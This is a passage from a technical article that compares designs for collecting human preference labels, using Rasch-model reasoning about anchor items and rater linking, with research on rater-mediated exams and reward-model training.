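- Design D divides the annotators into 100 blocks of 10. Everyone in a block labels the same 10 items, and each block shares one item with the next.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items covered | 10,000 | 10 | 1,204 | 901 |
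| Labels per item | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 (anchors) or 5 | 20 (shared) or 10 |
| Components | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Labels | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Unknowns in one dimension | 20,998 | 1,018 | 3,406 | 2,800 |
| Standard error of the difference between two annotators | undetermined | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.89 within a block, up to 8.9 between blocks |
| Standard error of an item's average preference, in percentage points | 50 | 1.6 | 1.6 (anchors) or 22 | 11 (shared) or 16 |

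Design A has fewer labels than unknowns. Without further assumptions, it identifies only the average preference on each item, and the estimates of those averages are very rough. Averages over many items are much more precise. For instance, the developer could measure how often people choose the more cautious response overall to within about one percentage point.

Design A has 1,000 components, but under random assignment its annotators' counts of cautious choices are still comparable if the items come from one pool and somebody has marked the more cautious response in each. One person's ten items then differ from another's only by chance. If thresholds have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of a difference between two annotators is about 1.08, not much larger than in designs B and C. The spread of the counts also shows how much people differ in caution. If screen position determines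 the positive label instead, everyone's expected count is five and the counts give no information about caution.

Design B identifies all four targets, but only for ten items. It measures each threshold with a standard error of about 0.06, and the best-case reliability of the ideal points is 0.71. It can also begin to test the shape of the population. For example, the population could be normal, or it could consist of two equal camps, one giving positive labels 71% of the time and the other 29%. If the ten items have a discrimination of 1, any pair of labels has the same distribution in both populations. But about 133 of the 1,000 annotators would give exactly five positive labels in the normal population, compared with 95 in the two camps. The sampling error is about 10, so the developer could probably distinguish the two populations.

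Design C also identifies all four targets, and covers 120 times as many items. Under the Rasch model, it locates people almost as well as design B does. However, outside the anchors, its estimates of average preferences and thresholds are very rough, with a standard error of about 0.95 for the thresholds. If discriminations are free, an item's discrimination can hardly be estimated from five labels, so the five-label items add less information about people. The standard error of a difference between annotators then rises towards 1.41, the value for the anchors alone. Four anchors are also too few to distinguish a normal population from two camps. The expected number of annotators with two positive anchor labels is 269 in the normal population and 256 in the two camps, a difference within the sampling error.

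### Error along a chain

Design D is connected and has far more labels than unknowns. In one dimension it identifies even a model with free discriminations, since one shared item is enough to link two blocks. But all the information linking one block to the next comes from that single item.

Effective resistance shows how the error builds up. It is 0.76 between an annotator and a shared item in the same block, and 0.8 between the two shared items of a block in the middle of the chain. These resistances add, so for two annotators whose blocks are $t\ge1$ steps apart, the variance of the estimated difference is

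$$2\times0.76+0.8(t-1)=0.72+0.8t.$$

| Steps between blocks | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 2.95 |
| 50 | 6.38 |
| 99 | 8.94 |

If ideal points have a standard deviation of 1, the true difference between two random people has a standard deviation of only 1.41. So beyond the first few blocks, the chain is less accurate than assuming everyone is the same. With the same number of labels, assigning annotators at random to the same 901 items, without blocks, would reduce the standard error to about 0.94 for almost any pair.

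Free discriminations make the chain worse, because an error in a shared item's discrimination stretches or flips the scale for every later block. With ten labels from each block and a true discrimination of 1, each block's estimate has a standard error of at least 0.63. The two blocks' estimates would have opposite signs at roughly one link in ten, so the scale would reverse direction about ten times along the chain. In two dimensions, one shared item isn't enough even in principle, because each link leaves three parameters free, or 297 in total, even though there are more than twice as many labels as unknowns.

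*There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music* used a chain of raters closed into a ring. Each of the 99 raters judged four pieces of music, two shared with the previous rater and two with the next, and the last rater shared two with the first. Closing the chain reduces the largest error, but the standard error for raters on opposite sides of the ring is still about five times that for neighbours. In design D, a ring would roughly halve the largest error, to 4.6.

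### Experiments with linking sets

Most experiments on these designs come from exams, where raters score students' performances. Here, a performance corresponds to an item, and a rater's severity corresponds to an annotator's ideal point.

Connecting the graph takes few ratings. Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* starts with 12 judges who each rate three essays from all 32 students, or 1,152 ratings. A minimal plan has 96 ratings, one per essay, and still puts everyone on one scale, though with low precision. The minimal plan works because the model gives each student one ability across all three essays, which links the judges who read them. Preference items have no such link unless a model of the text supplies one.

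It is less clear how many shared performances are enough for useful precision. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, notes that a common recommendation of at least five shared raters and five shared tasks was made without justification. Wind and Jones (2018), in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, varied the anchor set's size, its fit to the model and its position on the scale. Estimates for students and tasks were quite robust to all three, but estimates for raters were more sensitive to having fewer anchors. Yeates, McCray and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the influence of different linking patterns on the stability*, found that the estimates with 3, 6 or 8 anchors per rater correlated at 0.99 to 1.00.

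Yeates and colleagues' own results are much less reassuring. They used real data from an exam of practical skills, in which 113 medical students met one of eight separate groups of examiners. To link the groups, 76% of the examiners also scored four videos of students doing the task they had examined. A Rasch model then adjusted each student's score for the severity of their examiners. When Yeates and colleagues deleted some of the videos, the adjustments changed:

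| Videos per examiner | Median correlation with the four-video adjustments | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.87–0.97 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.65–0.94 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.36–0.91 |

Even these correlations are inflated, because each smaller set of videos is part of the full set. Adjustments from two separate pairs of videos had a median correlation of only 0.58. If both pairs are equally reliable, the standard formula for doubling a test's length gives a reliability of about 0.73 for all four videos.

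The two experiments are compatible. Wind and Jones simulated raters who behave as the model assumes, while real examiners may be strict about one student and lenient about another. The correlations also measure different things. A student's estimated ability depends mostly on their own performance, so it can be stable even if the adjustment for severity is poor. Ideal points are more like the severity adjustment than the ability estimate, so the medical exam is more relevant to a developer who wants to estimate them.

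DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, compared having all raters score a common set of students with having them overlap in scattered pairs. When only some students had two or more raters, the common set gave the smallest standard errors. A common set also does better in the constructed example. Suppose each annotator gives six labels to new items and uses the other four for linking. If the four are common anchors, the standard error of a difference between annotators is 1.41. If each linking label instead goes to an item shared with one other randomly chosen annotator, the standard error is about 2.45.

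DeMars and colleagues found that, with two raters per student, standard errors were slightly larger when each rater shared one student with each of many other raters than when each shared many students with only two. The calculation for design D suggests the opposite, since sharing with only two neighbours links raters in a chain or ring. The discrepancy may arise because the software's standard errors, which don't reflect even a complete disconnection, also miss error that builds up along a chain. Developers should compute the variance of the differences they care about from the full information matrix.

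When the links between raters are weak, adjusting scores for rater severity can also make them less accurate. In one experiment, eight raters scored the same 24 essays, and the researcher removed ratings to create 80 incomplete datasets, using 20 designs with four rater assignments each. The number of raters per essay mattered most. In the sparser designs, many essays' plain averages were closer to the complete results than their adjusted scores were. Adjusting removes the bias from a strict rater but adds the error in that rater's estimated severity, which can be larger than the bias. McEwen (2015), in *Development of a Software Prototype for Generating and Classifying Incomplete Many-Facet-Rasch Model*, built software that generates incomplete designs, so a developer can check them for disconnected subsets before collecting any ratings.

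Sparse designs may still reveal careless or biased raters. *Does Sparseness Matter?* (Wind, Jones and Grajeda, 2023) analysed simulated sparse ratings with a many-facet Rasch model and with generalizability theory, which divides the variance of scores among sources such as students and raters. Both methods gave useful information about rating quality, but the Rasch model more readily revealed biased raters and those who overuse the middle of the scale. In another simulation, *The Effects of Incomplete Rating Designs in Combination With Rater Effects*, Wind and Jones could detect problem raters when the design used systematic links, common anchors or a rotating "spiral" of shared performances, though each indicator's sensitivity varied.

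### Repairing a disconnected design

If the labels have already been collected and the graph is disconnected, an analyst can use group anchoring, which assumes that separate groups of raters are equally severe on average. In one test, researchers started with 30 trumpet and trombone auditions that all 13 judges had scored, then deleted ratings until three groups of judges had no auditions in common. Estimates of audition quality then had a correlation of −0.01 with the complete results. Group anchoring raised the correlation to 0.88, while designs with real links reached 0.92 to 0.95.

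*Group Anchoring in Rater‐Mediated Assessments with Sparse Designs and Rater Effects* (2026) extended this with simulations and ratings of 75 performances by 13 raters. Group anchoring again recovered students' abilities about as well as partly connected designs did, especially with more students. The results for rater severity were less stable, and the paper cautions that the method may not always suit an evaluation of raters. This is a serious limitation for preference data, because the analyst often wants to know the raters' positions. Group anchoring also assumes that the difference between groups is zero, so the analyst can't use the estimates to test whether the groups differ.

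In design D, group anchoring can still be more precise than linking blocks through their shared items. An analyst would ignore those items and assume that every block has the same average ideal point. Under random assignment, the true averages of two blocks differ by about 0.45 by chance. Including this error, the standard error for comparing two annotators in different blocks is about 0.96 however far apart their blocks are, compared with up to 8.9 through the chain of shared items. Group anchoring relies on random assignment, and with free discriminations the analyst would also have to assume that the blocks have the same spread and direction.

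Having a language model label all 10,000 items would connect the graph in design A, and under the Rasch model the standard error between two people would be a respectable 1.26. With free discriminations, however, there would be only 20,000 labels for 20,999 unknowns. A second language model would supply enough labels, but the method would still depend on both language models judging responses along the same dimension as people do. *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* (Casabianca, Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) found that automated scores didn't connect human raters adequately. It recommends a large set of responses that most or all raters score.

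### Choosing anchors

An anchor on which 95% of people agree wastes most of its labels, because a label with a 95% chance of being positive carries about a fifth as much information as one with a 50% chance. But an even split isn't enough, since people may be choosing at random between two equally good responses. A good anchor divides people consistently, which means that its discrimination is high.

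Strong anchors need to be spread out, because each one is informative only about people near its threshold. If four anchors with a discrimination of 2 all have thresholds at 0, they provide information of 4.0 about someone at 0 but only 0.28 about someone at +2. Placing the thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 lowers the information at 0 to 1.9 and raises it at +2 to 1.0. This is better if the developer wants to locate people with unusual views. Casabianca and colleagues also recommend covering the full score scale.

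*Strengthening the Ties That Bind* (Myford, 2000) tested which recordings work best as anchors in an exam of spoken English. All the raters scored six benchmark tapes, and Myford repeated the analysis with smaller sets of these tapes. High-scoring speakers gave the most stable links and low-scoring speakers the least stable. Speakers whose performance varied between questions were harder to rate but linked raters better than consistent speakers did, perhaps because one such tape covers more of the scale. High scorers' advantage doesn't follow from the theory, so a pilot is a better way to choose anchors than a rule about where they should lie on the scale.

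If the model has several dimensions, the anchors have to cover all of them. Four anchors about caution can't be used to measure how formal people like their answers to be. In two dimensions, four anchors are too few to identify a normal population by themselves, even if they are varied. That takes at least five, and checking the fit takes more.

Anchors should also look like ordinary items. *Exploring the Influence of Range Restrictions on Connectivity in Sparse Assessment Networks* warns that school principals who rate teachers may use more of the rating scale on anchor performances than in everyday observations. If annotators recognise anchors as a test and take more care over them, the anchors will put people on a scale that doesn't apply to their other labels. Mixing anchors in at random positions makes this less likely.

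Finally, some annotators should label an anchor twice, since repeats distinguish lasting disagreement from noise. The noise can be large. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response only 68% of the time. In design C, each annotator could repeat one of the four anchors in place of an ordinary item. Each anchor would then have 250 repeated pairs, enough to measure its lasting disagreement $\kappa$ with a standard error of about 0.06. The repeats would reduce the number of ordinary items from 1,200 to 1,000.

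### What the anchors displace

Designs A and B are the ends of a range. Let everyone label $c$ common anchors and give their other $10-c$ labels to new items. The new items don't help to link people, so the standard error of a difference between two annotators is $\sqrt{8/c}$, while each extra anchor removes 999 items:

| Anchors | Items covered | Standard error of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | undetermined |
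| 1 | 9,001 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 8,002 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 6,004 | 1.41 |
| 6 | 4,006 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.89 |

Labelling anchors this heavily is a poor use of the budget for an ordinary reward model, which learns only average preferences. The model learns almost nothing from the thousandth label on an anchor, while a label on a new item adds another prompt and two more responses to its training data. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict the share of people who would prefer each response. With 50,000 labels in total, 50,000 items with one label each gave better results than 5,000 items with ten. For Gemma-2-9B, the squared error was 0.076 instead of 0.097.

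Li and colleagues credit the variety of prompts, but they also used reinforcement learning for the single labels and supervised learning for the groups of ten. The training method clearly mattered, because with another reward function, single labels did slightly worse than groups of ten on a second model (0.119 against 0.114). The labels also came from a language model playing random personas, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much human annotators differ.

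Other evidence favours labelling more items over collecting more labels per item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicted how a panel of annotators would label emotions, and found that spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it at all 15 budgets tested. The difference was significant at 14 of them. On one dataset, the first additional label on an item reduced the prediction error by 0.58 units and the second by only 0.22. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that having people rate each document once gave more stable rankings of systems than having them rate half as many documents twice.

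A simple formula explains why. Suppose a budget of $B$ labels gives $K$ labels to each of $B/K$ random items, with independent annotators. If true scores vary between items with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ and labels of one item vary with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{label}}$, the average score has variance

$$\frac{K\sigma^2_{\text{item}}+\sigma^2_{\text{label}}}{B}.$$

This is always smallest at $K=1$. The advantage disappears when the developer needs to know how people divide on each item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that comparisons between two AI models could be most reproducible with as many as 100 labels per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) shows that the best number of labels per item can rise when the analysis tracks each rater across items. For one measure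 of error on the safety dataset DICES, it rose from 40 to 100.

A developer who wants varied training data and an estimate of how much people disagree can give anchors to only some annotators. If a random 200 of the 1,000 annotators label four anchors each, the anchors take 8% of the budget and the design still covers 9,204 items. Each correlation between two anchors would have a standard error of about 0.11, enough for a rough estimate of how strongly people differ on those items. The other 800 annotators would have no anchors, so this design suits a developer who wants to describe the population but doesn't need to locate each person in it.
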